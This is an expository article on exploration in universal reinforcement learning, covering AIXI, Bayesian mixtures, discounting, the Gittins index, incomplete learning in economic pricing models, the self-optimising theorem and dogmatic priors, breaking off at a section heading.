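# Exploration, dogmatic priors and asymptotically optimal universal agents

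## Agents, environments and Bayesian mixtures

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies learning by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and has to learn from experience which ways of acting bring the most reward. Exploitation, which means taking the action that looks best on present knowledge, conflicts with exploration, which means trying another action to find out whether it is better. Researchers understand this conflict well for slot machines and other small problems in which the same few situations recur. General reinforcement learning, which some authors call universal reinforcement learning, drops the assumptions that make those problems manageable and studies how an agent should act when its environment could be any computable process.

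The central model of the theory is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts with a probability for every computable environment, revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule as experience comes in, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. This expectation includes whatever the agent might gain later from information it collects now, so it already weighs exploration against exploitation. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, recount that Hutter had conjectured that in the long run AIXI would do as well, on average, as an agent that knew its environment from the start. Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010 by showing that AIXI at some point stops exploring. Later work has examined how badly a Bayesian agent can fail in this way, which other agents do better, and what they lose by exploring more.

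### The interaction

At each time step t, the agent chooses an action a_t, and the environment returns an observation o_t and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the two as machines joined by two tapes, where each machine writes on the tape that the other reads. The history h_t records all actions, observations and rewards before step t. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor commands and the data packets it sends over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

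A policy π is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each action, based on the whole history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward, based on the whole history and the latest action. The letter ν stands for any candidate environment and μ for the true one. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every possible history, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

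In this setting, what happens next can depend on the whole history, unlike in most of reinforcement learning. The textbook model is the Markov decision process, in which the next observation and reward depend only on the latest observation and action. If a Markov decision process has only a few states, an agent can return to each of them many times and try every action there. In a general environment, a door might open only if the agent pressed the right button ten thousand steps earlier, and the current observation might not show whether it did. Only the full history is sure to describe the situation completely, and it gets longer at every step, so the agent may never be in the same state twice. The environment may also contain traps, which are parts with low reward that the agent cannot leave.

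The theory assumes that there are finitely many actions and observations, and that the true environment belongs to a known, countable class M. The usual choice for M is the class of all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter defend this choice by the Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that a Turing machine can carry out anything we would intuitively call a computation. Extended to physics, the thesis is that the universe itself is computable. Leike adds that a physical system of finite volume and finite energy holds only a finite amount of information and changes state only finitely many times per second. A more questionable assumption is that the agent sits outside its environment and affects it only through actions. This fits a chess program better than a robot, whose computer is part of the world it acts on.

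### Value, discounting and the effective horizon

The agent's task is to collect reward, but an endless sum of rewards can be infinite. Each reward r_t therefore gets a discount weight γ_t ≥ 0, and the weights have a finite total. Write Γ_t for the tail sum γ_t + γ_{t+1} + γ_{t+2} + …, the weight that remains from step t onwards. The value of policy π in environment μ after history h_t is then

V_μ^π(h_t) = (1/Γ_t) · E[γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + γ_{t+2} r_{t+2} + …],

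where E is the expectation over everything that may follow h_t when π acts in μ. The optimal value V_μ*(h_t) is the highest value that any policy can reach from that history.

Every long-run statement in the theory depends on the factor 1/Γ_t. The total weight is finite, so the weight remaining from step t onwards goes to 0 as t grows. Without the factor, every value would go to 0 too, however well or badly the agent did, and any policy would "approach" the optimal value. For example, with weights γ_t = 0.9^t, the remaining weight Γ_100 is about 0.00027. An agent that collects the maximal reward at every step from step 100 onwards would have an unnormalised value of 0.00027, an agent that collects nothing would have 0, and the difference would keep shrinking at later steps. Dividing by the remaining weight gives the two agents values of 1 and 0 at step 100 and at every later step.

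How far ahead the agent has to plan depends on how fast the weights fall. The effective horizon H_t(ε) is the smallest number of steps k for which Γ_{t+k}/Γ_t ≤ ε, so the next k steps hold all but at most a fraction ε of the remaining weight. Leike shows that cutting the calculation off at this horizon changes a value by at most ε.

With geometric discounting, γ_t = γ^t for some fixed γ below 1, the tail sum is Γ_t = γ^t/(1−γ), and the fraction of weight left after k further steps is γ^k. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the horizon is the smallest k with 0.9^k ≤ 0.05. Since 0.9^28 is about 0.052 and 0.9^29 is about 0.047, the horizon is 29 steps. For γ = 0.99 it is 299 steps. The horizon does not depend on t, so an agent looks as far ahead at its millionth step as at its first.

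With some other weights, the horizon grows over time. Lattimore and Hutter use γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), which gives Γ_t = 1/t. The fraction left after k steps is t/(t+k), which falls to 5% at k = 19t. The horizon is therefore 19 steps at the start, 1,900 steps at step 100 and 19 million steps at step one million. Lattimore and Hutter consider a growing horizon natural because people also tend to become less short-sighted as they get older. They have a technical motive as well. The growth of the horizon determines which long-run guarantees are possible, because an agent that looks further ahead needs longer experiments to find out what a course of action is worth.

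### Prior, posterior and mixture

If the agent knew μ, it would only have to compute the best policy. It does not know μ, and the Bayesian way of dealing with this is to give every environment ν in M a positive weight w(ν), the prior, with weights that add up to 1. The Bayesian mixture ξ is the weighted average

ξ = Σ w(ν) · ν,

with the sum over all ν in M. After history h_t the weight of ν becomes its posterior

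w(ν | h_t) = w(ν) · ν(h_t) / ξ(h_t),

where ν(h_t) is the probability that ν gives to the observations and rewards in h_t, given the actions in it. One can also do this a step at a time, as Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, do in their survey: multiply each weight by the probability that ν gave to what has just happened, and divide by the probability that the mixture gave to it.

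Suppose M contains just two environments, "rich" and "poor", and the agent has two actions. The safe action pays 0.5 in both environments. The gamble pays 1 with probability 0.8 in the rich environment and 0.2 in the poor one, and otherwise pays 0. Let the prior be 0.25 for rich and 0.75 for poor. Under the mixture, the gamble wins with probability 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. If the agent gambles and wins, the weight of the rich environment rises to 0.25 × 0.8 / 0.35, about 0.57, and the predicted chance of winning next time rises to about 0.54. If it gambles and loses, the weight falls to 0.25 × 0.2 / 0.65, about 0.077, and the predicted chance falls to about 0.25. If it takes the safe action, the weights do not change, because both environments assign probability 1 to the reward it receives.

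A Bayes-optimal agent maximises expected value under its own mixture. Since ξ itself gives probabilities for the next observation and reward, this is ordinary planning in a single known environment. The value of a policy in ξ is the average of its values in the separate environments, weighted by the posterior. In the example, with γ = 0.9, the policy that gambles until losses outnumber wins and then plays safe for ever has a value of about 0.736 in the rich environment and 0.455 in the poor one, so its value in the mixture is 0.25 × 0.736 + 0.75 × 0.455 ≈ 0.525. Playing safe from the start has a value of 0.5. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore gambles, although the next gamble has an expected reward of only 0.35, because under its prior the expected later gains from exploring outweigh the lower immediate reward.

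AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for a universal prior, which gives positive weight to every computable environment (strictly, to every environment in a slightly larger class, which also allows an environment to stop producing observations). The standard weights are 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. Simple environments therefore start with far more weight than complicated ones, and ten extra bits of program length reduce the weight by a factor of about a thousand. Program length depends on the programming language, here a universal Turing machine (an abstract computer that can run any program), so changing the machine changes the weights. This matters little for pure prediction, because it adds at most a constant number of errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no such guarantee,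 so "AIXI" names a family of agents, one for each machine, whose behaviour can differ a great deal. None of these agents is computable, but theorists study AIXI as an ideal case, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents it as the upper bound of a formal measure of machine intelligence.

### The exploration problem and asymptotic optimality

In the earlier two-environment example, the first gamble loses one time in five even if the true environment is the rich one. After such a loss, the rich environment has weight 0.077, and one more gamble followed by the best possible play is worth about 0.48 under the mixture, less than the 0.5 of the safe action. So the agent plays safe. Because the safe action leaves the weights unchanged, the agent faces the same calculation at every later step and never gambles again. It earns 0.5 forever where 0.8 was available, and it never observes anything that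 counts as evidence against playing safe.

This is the exploration problem in its smallest form. The agent has made no error by its own standard, since on its evidence the gamble really was not worth taking. Whether that excuses it depends on what one demands of a learning agent. An obvious demand, and one that does not mention the agent's prior, is that it should in the end act as well as if it had known the environment. A policy π is asymptotically optimal in the class M if, for every environment μ in M,

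V_μ*(h_t) − V_μ^π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞,

on the histories that π itself produces in μ. Histories are random, so there are several things that "→ 0" can mean, and the strong, weak and in-mean versions of asymptotic optimality differ on this point. In the run just described the gap stays at 0.3, so the Bayes-optimal agent misses even this goal in a class of two environments.

The definition does not limit how long convergence may take. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, think that concrete convergence rates are probably unattainable for classes this large. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, relax the definition slightly by requiring only that the gap in the limit be no larger than a chosen ε.

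Both values in the gap are computed from h_t, the history the agent has actually reached, so the agent is compared with the best policy from that point on. An agent that wasted its first million steps can therefore still be asymptotically optimal, which seems fair for a learner. An agent that fell into a trap can also be asymptotically optimal, because no policy does better than any other inside the trap and the gap is 0. Lattimore and Hutter point this out, and regard it as an apparently unavoidable consequence of learning in environments where some mistakes are irreversible.

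## Why a Bayesian experimenter can rationally stop experimenting

In the two-environment example, the agent was willing to gamble and stopped only because its first gamble lost. A Bayesian agent can also rationally stop experimenting without any bad luck, even when a single try would settle the question. Economists had studied this effect in similarly small problems long before anyone asked whether AIXI explores enough.

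### One untried arm

In a bandit problem, an agent pulls one of several slot machine arms at each step and receives a reward. Suppose there are two arms. The known arm pays s at every step. The unknown arm either pays 1 at every step, with prior probability p, or pays 0 at every step, and the agent can find out which by pulling it once.

If the agent never tries the unknown arm, its value is s. If it tries once, then with probability p it has found an arm that pays 1 and stays there, which is worth 1. With probability 1 − p it earns nothing for one step and then goes back to the known arm, which is worth γs. The try is therefore worth

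p + (1 − p)γs,

and this is more than s exactly when

p > s(1 − γ)/(1 − γs).

With s = 0.5, the threshold is 9.1% for γ = 0.9, 1.0% for γ = 0.99 and 0.1% for γ = 0.999. The threshold falls as γ rises because a failed try loses one step's reward, while a successful one increases the reward at every later step, and a more patient agent gives those later steps more weight. But the threshold stays above 0 for every γ below 1. An agent with γ = 0.9 and p = 5% is below its threshold, so it pulls the known arm. Like the safe action in the earlier example, this gives it no new information, so its belief stays at 5% and it never tries the other arm.

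A growing horizon changes this. With the weights 1/(t(t+1)) that Lattimore and Hutter use, step t carries a fraction 1/(t+1) of the remaining weight, and the threshold for s = 0.5 becomes 1/(t+2). This threshold falls toward zero (it is below 1% after step 98), so every agent that gives the good arm a positive probability p eventually tries it.

Now suppose that a failed try breaks the machine, so that the agent earns 0 at every later step whichever arm it pulls. The try is then worth p, and the agent makes it only if p > s. With s = 0.5, the threshold is 50% for γ = 0.9, for γ = 0.999 and for the growing horizon. A more patient agent is no more willing to try, because the loss lasts as long as the gain would have. The information from the try has no value either, because no action can improve the agent's reward after a failure. The dogmatic priors that keep AIXI from exploring work the same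 way, by making the agent expect permanent zero reward if it departs from one fixed policy.

### The Gittins index

The threshold formula also works in the other direction. Fix p and ask how much the known arm would have to pay for the agent to be indifferent between the two. The answer is

s = p/(1 − γ + γp).

For p = 20% and γ = 0.9 this is about 0.71, although the expected reward of the next pull is only 0.2. The difference is the value of the chance to learn. A success raises the figure to 1 and a failure lowers it to 0.

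This break-even reward is the Gittins index of the unknown arm. One can calculate any arm's index from the agent's current belief about that arm alone. The natural rule is to pull the arm with the highest index, though, as *Gittins Index, Pandora's Box, and Miller's Model of Learning and Labor Market* (2021) remarks, it is not obvious that this rule is the best one. John Gittins proved, first with Jones in 1974 and then in a 1979 paper, that the rule gives the Bayes-optimal balance between exploring and exploiting for discounted bandits with independent arms.

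It also shows how stopping happens. An arm that the agent has left keeps its index, because the agent learns nothing more about it. The agent returns only if the index of its current arm falls below the index of the arm it left. If the best arm had a few bad results early on, and a mediocre arm then turns out to be reliably mediocre, the agent may never return to the best arm. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) treats the problem for bandits in general. "Endogenous data" is the economists' term for data that depend on the decision-maker's own choices.

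The theorem requires the arms to be independent. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, give the example of an employer choosing a team. Two possible teams may share a member, and one candidate's performance can reveal something about others with similar qualifications, so the index solution does not apply. A general environment is much further from the theorem's conditions because an action can change the effects of every later action.

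### Sellers who never find the right price

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied the problem for a seller who does not know how strong demand is and can find out only by charging a price and watching whether people buy, so each price acts as an arm. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, summarise his result. Even a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices, discounts future profit and follows the optimal policy may never learn the true demand, and with positive probability settles on the wrong price and stays there.

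Rothschild's phrase for this was "persistence of error", according to Fishman and Gandal (1992), in *Experimentation in a Duopoly*, who boil it down to two periods. Customers are willing to pay either a low price v_l or a high price v_h, and the seller gives the high one probability q. Charging v_h in the first period reveals the truth but risks selling nothing. For a monopolist who weighs both periods equally, the test is worth making only if

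q > v_l/(2v_h − v_l).

If the two prices are 1 and 2, the threshold is one third, so a monopolist with q = 0.3 charges 1 both times, even if customers would have paid 2.

Fishman and Gandal then add a competitor and assume that second-period customers all go to whichever firm sold more in the first. If only one firm tests the high price and the test fails, that firm also loses its future sales. Neither firm tests when q is below v_l/v_h, which is one half in the example. A seller who ignores the second period has the same threshold. As with the broken slot machine, a failed test removes the future opportunities to use its result.

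With a finite price list, every experiment costs a definite amount. To allow smaller, less expensive experiments, McLennan (1984), in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, let the seller choose any price within a range. He assumed that one of two linear demand curves is the true one. Harrison and colleagues report that he showed learning can still fail under the optimal discounted policy. For some pairs of curves, prices converge with positive probability to the one price at which both curves predict the same sales.

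Harrison and colleagues use two demand curves to show how this can happen. On the steep curve, a customer buys at price x with probability 1.4 − 0.9x, and on the flat curve with probability 0.8 − 0.3x. At a price of 1, both probabilities are 0.5, so a seller cannot learn which curve is true from sales at that price, however many there are. The best price is about 0.78 if the steep curve is true and 1.33 if the flat one is. A seller who stays at 1 loses about 8% of the attainable revenue in the first case and 6% in the second.

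Suppose the seller gives the flat curve probability 2/3. The price with the highest expected revenue is then exactly 1. Raising it to 1.1 would lower expected revenue by only 0.005, but the probabilities of a sale under the two curves would be 0.41 and 0.47, and the seller would need many customers to tell them apart. For small price changes, both the lost revenue and the information gained shrink with the square of the change. A smaller test therefore doesn't yield more information per unit of lost revenue, and whether to test at all depends on how much the seller cares about later customers. Without noise, demand at a price of 1.01 would reveal the true curve at almost no cost.

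Later work looked for general conditions. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, study a decision-maker who controls a random process over an infinite horizon with discounting and can sacrifice present reward for information. They prove that, under general conditions, beliefs converge to a limit. The limit need not be the truth, because complete learning is optimal in only some problems. Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991), in *Optimal Learning by Experimentation*, analyse problems first without noise and then with it. They find that whether the agent eventually reaches the highest payoff depends crucially on local properties of the payoff function, such as smoothness. These economists showed that an optimal policy can fail to find the truth even with an infinite future ahead of it.

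### Greedy play

Short-sightedness does not fully explain this failure, although it causes a similar one in a greedy agent. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest expected immediate reward and gives no weight to what it might learn. In the first slot-machine example, with s = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, it tries the unknown arm only if p is above 50%. The Bayes-optimal agent does weigh what it might learn, and tries the arm from 9.1% upwards. Between those figures only the greedy agent fails to try the arm, and below 9.1% both do.

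The greedy seller in the pricing example gets stuck at once if it starts with probability 2/3 on the flat curve, because it charges 1 and its belief never changes. Harrison and colleagues show that greedy pricing often ends up stuck in the same way from other starting beliefs. In their setting, the seller's belief converges to the truth exponentially fast if the policy always keeps the two predicted sales probabilities at least a fixed distance apart. They use this result to construct two variants of greedy pricing whose total expected loss, compared with a seller who knew the curve, stays below a constant however many customers arrive.

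In the textbook failure for ordinary bandits, a greedy agent tries each of two arms once, then always pulls the one with the higher average reward. Suppose the better arm wins 80% of the time and the other 50%. There is a 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% chance that the better arm loses on its first pull and the other wins. The agent then never pulls the better arm again, because that arm's average stays at 0 while the other's stays above 0.

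Greedy play fails with substantial probability even after many initial samples of each arm, according to 2023 results by Banihashem and colleagues, as summarized in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026). It also fails when the agent is modestly optimistic or pessimistic. Similar failures occur for a greedy agent with a Bayesian prior, though this result assumes that the prior leaves every combination of average rewards open. The 2026 paper concludes that failure with positive probability is the typical case for bandits with finitely many arms.

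That leaves bandits with a known structure, where pulling one arm reveals something about the others. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, found exactly when greedy play fails there. Their algorithm has a finite list of candidate reward functions, each giving an average reward for every arm. After some warm-up samples, it repeatedly picks the candidate that best fits the rewards so far and pulls that candidate's best arm.

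The danger is a decoy, a false candidate that picks the wrong arm as best but correctly predicts that arm's average reward. As long as the algorithm pulls that arm, the rewards fit the decoy as well as they fit the truth. In the slot-machine example, if the unknown arm really pays 1, the candidate "it pays 0" is a decoy, because it picks the known arm, which pays 0.5 as predicted. If the agent instead knew that the two arms' averages add up to 1, there would be no decoy, because seeing one arm average 0.4 would show that the other averages 0.6.

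Slivkins and colleagues prove that, if there is a decoy and the warm-up takes one sample per arm, the algorithm pulls the decoy's arm forever with positive probability. Its expected regret, the total reward it loses compared with always pulling the best arm, then grows in proportion to time. Without a decoy, regret grows only logarithmically, but the problem is then so easy that any reasonable algorithm succeeds.

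Decoys are common. Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy play fails for almost all problems in which rewards are a linear or polynomial function of the arm, or in which similar arms merely have similar rewards. However, their guaranteed lower bound on the probability of failure may be very small, and greedy play succeeds in some problems. For example, it succeeds when each choice comes with a context, such as the details of the current user, rewards are linear, and the contexts vary enough.

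An external constraint can make a greedy algorithm explore, just as varied contexts can. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (2025) studies an algorithm that must earn a minimum revenue from every arm. With a single context, this requirement forces the greedy algorithm to keep pulling every arm, which also improves its estimates. With two contexts, it can meet the minimum while pulling each arm in the wrong context. In the counterexample, each arm earns 2 in one context and 1 in the other, and with constant probability the algorithm settles on the assignment that earns 1 in both.

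### Whether stopping is a mistake

Greedy play is a mistake by the agent's own standard whenever the expected benefit of information exceeds the reward given up to get it, because a policy that explores then has a higher expected value under the same prior. The Bayes-optimal agent doesn't make this mistake, since no policy has a higher expected value under its prior. Suppose 1,000 agents have s = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and p = 5%, and the prior is accurate, so the unknown arm is good for 50 of them. If all of them tried it, those 50 would gain 0.5 each, or 25 in total, while the other 950 would lose 0.05 each, or 47.5 in total. The group therefore does better if nobody tries the arm, even though 50 agents lose half of the attainable reward forever.

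Such an agent also does not deceive itself, since it still gives the good arm a probability of 5% after a million steps and could work out in advance that it would never learn whether the arm is good. A critic has to object to the prior, the discounting or the use of expected value as the goal. Asymptotic optimality rejects expected value, because good results in other environments cannot make up for failure in the environment where the arm is good. Thompson sampling, which draws an environment from the posterior and acts for a while as if it were the true one, would sooner or later draw that environment and try the arm.

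The two standards can be close. Easley and Kiefer (1989) prove in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data* that, for any ε > 0, some policy within ε of the optimal value lets the decision-maker learn every parameter the data can identify. Other policies just as close to the optimum behave very differently in the long run. In the slot-machine example, the agent can stay close to the optimum by delaying its try. Trying at once lowers its value by 0.0225, from 0.5 to 0.4775, but planning to try 30 steps from now lowers its present value by less than 0.001. When the time comes, trying will reduce expected value as much as it does today, so an agent that maximises expected value will drop the plan. If a failed try breaks the machine, a plan to try 60 steps from now also lowers present value by less than 0.001, but an agent that carries it out has a 95% chance of earning nothing from then on.

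## What a Bayesian agent learns about actions it does not take

An agent that never tries the unknown arm still predicts its own future correctly, because it expects s from the known arm at every step and gets it. More generally, a Bayesian agent eventually predicts the results of its own behaviour correctly in any environment, however complicated, to which its prior gives positive weight. There is no such guarantee for actions it does not take, so it can go on wrongly believing that its behaviour is the best available.

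### A bound on the total prediction error

The mixture ξ is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is w(μ) · μ. For every history h, therefore,

ξ(h) ≥ w(μ) · μ(h), and so ln(μ(h)/ξ(h)) ≤ ln(1/w(μ)).

Both μ(h) and ξ(h) are products of one probability per step, so the logarithm on the left is a sum with one term per step. If μ generates the observations, the expected value of the term for step k is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the mixture's. This standard measure of prediction error is 0 if the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Call it d_k. Averaging over the histories that a policy π produces in μ gives

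E[d_1 + d_2 + … + d_t] ≤ ln(1/w(μ)).

The right-hand side does not depend on t, so it also bounds the total error over an infinite future. For w(μ) = 2^−10 the bound is 10 · ln 2, about 6.9 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). The expected error can therefore be 0.01 nats or more on at most 693 steps. An error of 0.01 nats means the mixture's probability for any next event is off by at most about 0.07.

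Leike counts mistakes directly in a deterministic environment. Suppose the agent always guesses the observation with the highest probability under its mixture. Whenever the guess is wrong, the observation that occurred had probability at most one half, so ξ(h) falls by at least half. But ξ(h) cannot fall below 2^−10, so the agent guesses wrong at most ten times, however long it runs.

Neither calculation shows when the errors will occur. Leike points out that, for pure prediction with a universal prior, the total number of errors is small, but the probability that the mixture gives to the correct next symbol can approach 1 more slowly than any computable function.

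An agent can also satisfy the bound by avoiding whatever it cannot predict. In the earlier example with a rich and a poor environment, the rich one had prior weight 0.25, so the bound on total error is ln 4, about 1.39 nats, if the rich environment is the true one. The first gamble then adds 0.43 nats. If that gamble loses, the agent plays safe from then on and correctly predicts a reward of 0.5 with certainty, so its total error stays 0.96 nats below the bound.

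### From predictions to values

Good predictions of the next step are not enough for the agent to estimate the value of its policy, because small errors could add up over a long horizon. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published a theorem that gives a condition under which long-range predictions also become accurate. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probabilities, and another gives positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive. As both watch the same data, the largest difference between their probabilities over all future events goes to 0 with probability 1. This includes events that concern the whole infinite future, such as "all ravens are black".

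The inequality ξ(h) ≥ w(μ) · μ(h) ensures that the mixture meets the theorem's condition. Since values lie between 0 and 1, the value of π in the mixture and its value in the true environment can differ by no more than the largest difference in probabilities. Leike concludes that for every policy π and every μ in the class,

V_ξ^π(h_t) − V_μ^π(h_t) → 0 with probability 1,

on the histories that π produces in μ. Hutter had proved a weaker version in his 2005 book, with convergence in mean.

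The result holds even if the environment is not stationary and has no small set of recurring states. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) stresses that Bayesian predictions converge even where the future differs from the past. Convergence does require a "grain of truth", the game theorists' name for a positive prior weight on the true process. Without it, w(μ) is 0 and the bound is infinite. One can defeat any predictor by always producing the symbol it considers less likely. For AIXI's mixture, the resulting sequence cannot be computable, because otherwise the bound would apply to it.

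### Two environments that the agent cannot tell apart

The expectation in the bound is only over histories that the agent's policy can produce. A history containing an action the policy never takes has probability 0, so the mixture's prediction errors after that action add nothing to the total, however large they are.

Suppose the agent can wait or open a door, and its prior assigns weight 0.1 to an environment called "treasure", 0.4 to "pit" and 0.5 to "poor". Until the agent opens the door, waiting pays 1 with probability 0.6 in treasure and pit and with probability 0.3 in poor, and otherwise pays 0. From the moment the agent first opens the door, it receives 1 forever in treasure and 0 forever in pit and poor.

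Under this prior, waiting forever has a value of 0.45 and opening the door at once has a value of 0.1, so the agent waits. It does learn from waiting. If 12 of the first 20 steps pay off, the weight of the poor environment falls from 50% to about 2%, and it goes on falling toward 0 if one of the other two is the true one. The odds between treasure and pit are

w(treasure | h)/w(pit | h) = [w(treasure)/w(pit)] · [treasure(h)/pit(h)].

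As long as the door stays shut, both environments assign the same probability to every history, so the second factor is 1 and the odds remain 1 to 4. The weights approach 0.2 and 0.8. Opening the door is then worth 0.2 and waiting is worth 0.6, so the agent never opens it, however it discounts future rewards. If the treasure environment is the true one, the agent correctly predicts that 60% of steps give a reward and correctly values its policy at 0.6, but it misses the value of 1 it could get by opening the door.

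The posterior has settled without identifying the true environment. Leike proves a general version of this result. The difference between an environment's predictions and the mixture's predictions about the agent's own future, averaged over the posterior, goes to 0 in expectation. The posterior must therefore concentrate on environments that agree about what the agent will see if it keeps to its policy. These environments may disagree about everything else, and their relative weights then depend on the prior.

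If the true environment μ is computable, so is an environment that differs from it only in what happens when the agent takes a certain action after step 1,000. A universal prior therefore gives this second environment positive weight, and an agent that never takes the action after that step cannot rule it out. Leike and Hutter build their dogmatic priors on a similar environment, which behaves like the Bayesian mixture for as long as the agent follows a chosen policy.

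### When on-policy learning is enough

Nevertheless, Bayes-optimal agents do find the best policy in some classes of environments. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) gave a sufficient condition for this, now usually called the self-optimising theorem. "Self-optimising" means much the same as asymptotically optimal. Roughly, if any policy is asymptotically optimal in a class, the Bayes-optimal policy is too.

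The proof compares the Bayes-optimal policy with some other policy π_t that starts from the same history h_t. Write gap_ν(π) for V_ν*(h_t) − V_ν^π(h_t), the amount by which π falls short in ν. Then

w(μ | h_t) · gap_μ(Bayes) ≤ Σ w(ν | h_t) · gap_ν(Bayes) ≤ Σ w(ν | h_t) · gap_ν(π_t).

The first inequality holds because no gap is negative. The second holds because the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average value under the posterior, and therefore the smallest average gap. For example, if the true environment μ has a posterior weight of 0.001 and π_t has an average gap of 0.00001, the Bayesian gap in μ is at most 0.01. If the gap of π_t goes to 0 in every environment, the right-hand side goes to 0, and so does the Bayesian gap in μ unless the posterior weight of μ also goes to 0. This weight almost surely doesn't go to 0. The probability that it ever falls to 1% of its prior value, for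 instance, is at most 1%.

The theorem is easy to misread, and Leike reports that it has caused great confusion. It requires the policies π_t to be close to optimal from the history that its conclusion is about, not just from histories they generate themselves. In the slot machine example with γ = 0.9, the agent gives the unknown arm a 5% chance of being good. If someone else pulls that arm once at the start, the Bayesian agent sees the result and acts optimally from then on, but left to itself, it never pulls the arm. A conclusion about the agent's own behaviour therefore requires checking the condition on the agent's own history. Hutter notes that this history is hard to characterise, so in practice one has to prove the condition for all possible histories of actions.

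He does this for ergodic Markov decision processes, which he defines as those where some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. The comparison policy is deliberately crude. It acts at random for a while, uses the results to estimate the probability of each transition between states, and then follows the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were exact. It ignores everything that happened before it starts, so it works equally well after any history, including the Bayesian agent's own.

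The random phase must be long enough to give good estimates but short compared with the time left to use them. For an agent that maximises its average reward over a lifetime of m steps, Hutter uses about m^(2/3) random steps. In a lifetime of one million steps, that is 10,000 steps, or 1%. The estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of random steps, so in this example it is also 1%, up to constants that depend on the environment.

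With discounting, the horizon must grow. Hutter's condition is that γ_{t+1}/γ_t → 1, so any fixed number of steps eventually carries a negligible share of the remaining weight. Under the weights 1/(t(t+1)), a random phase of 1,000 steps takes up half of the remaining weight at step 1,000 but only 0.1% at step one million. The phase can then grow slowly while its share of the remaining weight goes to 0, and the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that its gap goes to 0 with probability 1. The agent does not have to carry out the random phase itself, because by definition it does at least as well on average under its posterior as a policy that does.

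Geometric discounting does not satisfy the condition. For γ = 0.99, the next 1,000 steps always hold more than 99.99% of the remaining weight. The slot machine example shows that the condition matters, because the agent gets stuck when γ = 0.9 even though the environment is a Markov decision process with a single state.

Neither result extends to the class of all computable environments, because it contains pairs like treasure and pit. For any policy followed from a history in which the door is still shut, let q be the expected share of the remaining discount weight that falls after the door opens. The policy falls short of the optimal value by 0.4(1 − q) in the treasure environment and by 0.6q in the pit environment. For every q, at least one of these shortfalls is 0.24 or more. No comparison policy can therefore be close to optimal in both environments, even if it chooses at random or waits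 a long time before opening the door, so the self-optimising theorem's condition fails on the agent's own history.

As with the broken slot machine, a growing horizon does not help, even if the loss is temporary. If a failed test always uses up half of the agent's remaining discount weight, waiting does not reduce that fraction. In an ergodic Markov decision process with finitely many states, by contrast, the time needed for a good test does not depend on when the agent starts it. Agents that seek information for its own sake can also learn about untaken actions, but only by giving up reward that a Bayes-optimal agent would keep.

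### False beliefs about untried moves in games

Several players can be stuck like this at once in a self-confirming equilibrium, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined in 1993. Each player chooses a best reply to what they believe about the others, and no belief conflicts with the play they observe, but beliefs about moves that nobody makes may be false. A Nash equilibrium is more demanding because each player's strategy must be a best reply to the others' actual strategies, including what they would do in situations that never arise.

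A three-player game shows the difference. The first player can pass or stop. If the first player passes, the second player can also pass or stop. If both pass, each gets 1. If either stops, the third player chooses left or right without knowing who stopped. Left gives the first player 3 and the second 0, and right does the reverse.

Suppose the first player expects the third to choose right, and the second expects the third to choose left. Each expects 0 from stopping, so both pass. The third player never moves, so the first two can repeat the game forever without learning that at least one of them is mistaken. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because if the third player would choose left with probability q, stopping is worth 3q to the first player and 3(1 − q) to the second, and one of these is at least 1.5.

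The treasure environment is the same situation with one player. The agent's policy is a best reply to its posterior, and its posterior fits everything it sees, but its belief about the door is wrong. In the game, the untried move leads to another player's decision instead of a fixed rule of the environment. In both cases, the evidence is missing because no one tries the move.

Recent work finds equilibria of this type among Bayesian agents that learn about one another. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and prove that, given a grain of truth, such agents converge to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium". The concept draws on the subjective equilibria of Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is close to a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate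 with those of the others. A grain of truth is harder to guarantee here than in the single-agent case, because each agent's hypotheses must cover other agents that are forming hypotheses about it.

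## Priors that keep a universal agent from exploring

Orseau proved in 2010 that, for every universal prior, AIXI stops exploring in some computable environment. Five years later, Leike and Hutter constructed priors that make AIXI follow an arbitrary policy in nearly any environment, because the agent expects to lose all future reward if it deviates even once.

### How AIXI comes to stop exploring

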